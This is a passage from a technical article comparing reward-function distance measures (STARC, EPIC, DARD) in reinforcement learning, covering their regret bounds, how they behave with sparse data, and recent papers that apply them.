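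c(r)(s,a) = E[r(s,a,S') + γV(S') − V(s)], averaged over the next state S'.

This is the advantage of each action under that policy. The remaining steps are to divide c(r) by its size for each reward and measure the distance between the two results.

The distance d is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Skalse and colleagues proved that the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂ satisfies

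loss ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × d,

and that for some such pair of policies

loss ≥ L × (best true return − worst true return) × d.

U and L are positive constants that do not depend on the two rewards, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The upper bound also applies to agents that stop training before they find the best policy. Any two distances that satisfy both bounds, including any two STARC distances, differ by at most constant factors.

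EPIC has no such guarantee. Its bound is proportional to the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the choice of policy hardly matters. If two rewards agree on very large values for impossible moves and the coverage distribution includes those moves, their correlation can be close to 1 while they disagree on every move the agent can make. DARD has no proven bound. Its last average also depends on s and s' together, so its standard version may not be a shaped version of the original reward.

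In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with lost return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates were still in the expected order, with 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward.

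Like a DARD distance, a STARC distance is specific to one set of dynamics. For example, the reward of 0.9, 0 and −2 is at distance zero from the true reward in the original S-A-B environment, but at the maximum distance once b means "stay". Skalse and colleagues reply that an evaluator can use the dynamics of the environment where the agent will act. This works if that environment, or a simulator of it, is available before deployment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses STARC distances for its theoretical results on transfer.

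### Sparse data and recent uses

All three distances are harder to calculate from recordings, because recordings can omit many transitions. On a grid of 100 squares, an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) simulated how missing transitions affect the standard version of EPIC, using eight states and random potentials. When every transition was sampled, the shaping cancelled exactly. When a third were missing, the standardised reward for one transition had a standard deviation of 2.84 across simulations, and when 77% were missing, it was 7.36.

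Their alternative adds further averages so that the potentials cancel mostly over moves in the data. They also object that STARC needs a value function, which in a large environment can take nearly as much computation as the policy that a direct comparison is supposed to avoid computing.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances where a dataset includes the true rewards. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC in this way and reports distances of 0.47 to 0.54 on four robot-arm tasks for its method, and 0.56 to 0.71 for the alternatives. A distance of 0.71 means no correlation, so the worst alternative was no better than an unrelated reward. The best result, a distance of 0.47, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.56.

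*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning vision-language reward models brought their rewards closer to the true ones in every environment tested. It describes EPIC as capturing only differences that affect optimal behaviour. That is true across all possible dynamics, but within one environment EPIC can also capture differences that leave optimal behaviour unchanged.

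*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applies EPIC to rewards that language models write as code and revise after each round of training. Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and the models mainly adjusted the weights. The paper cites its analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence for this.

Finding that a reward is close to a benchmark's reward is reassuring only if the benchmark's reward describes the task well. In the same study, on walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural.
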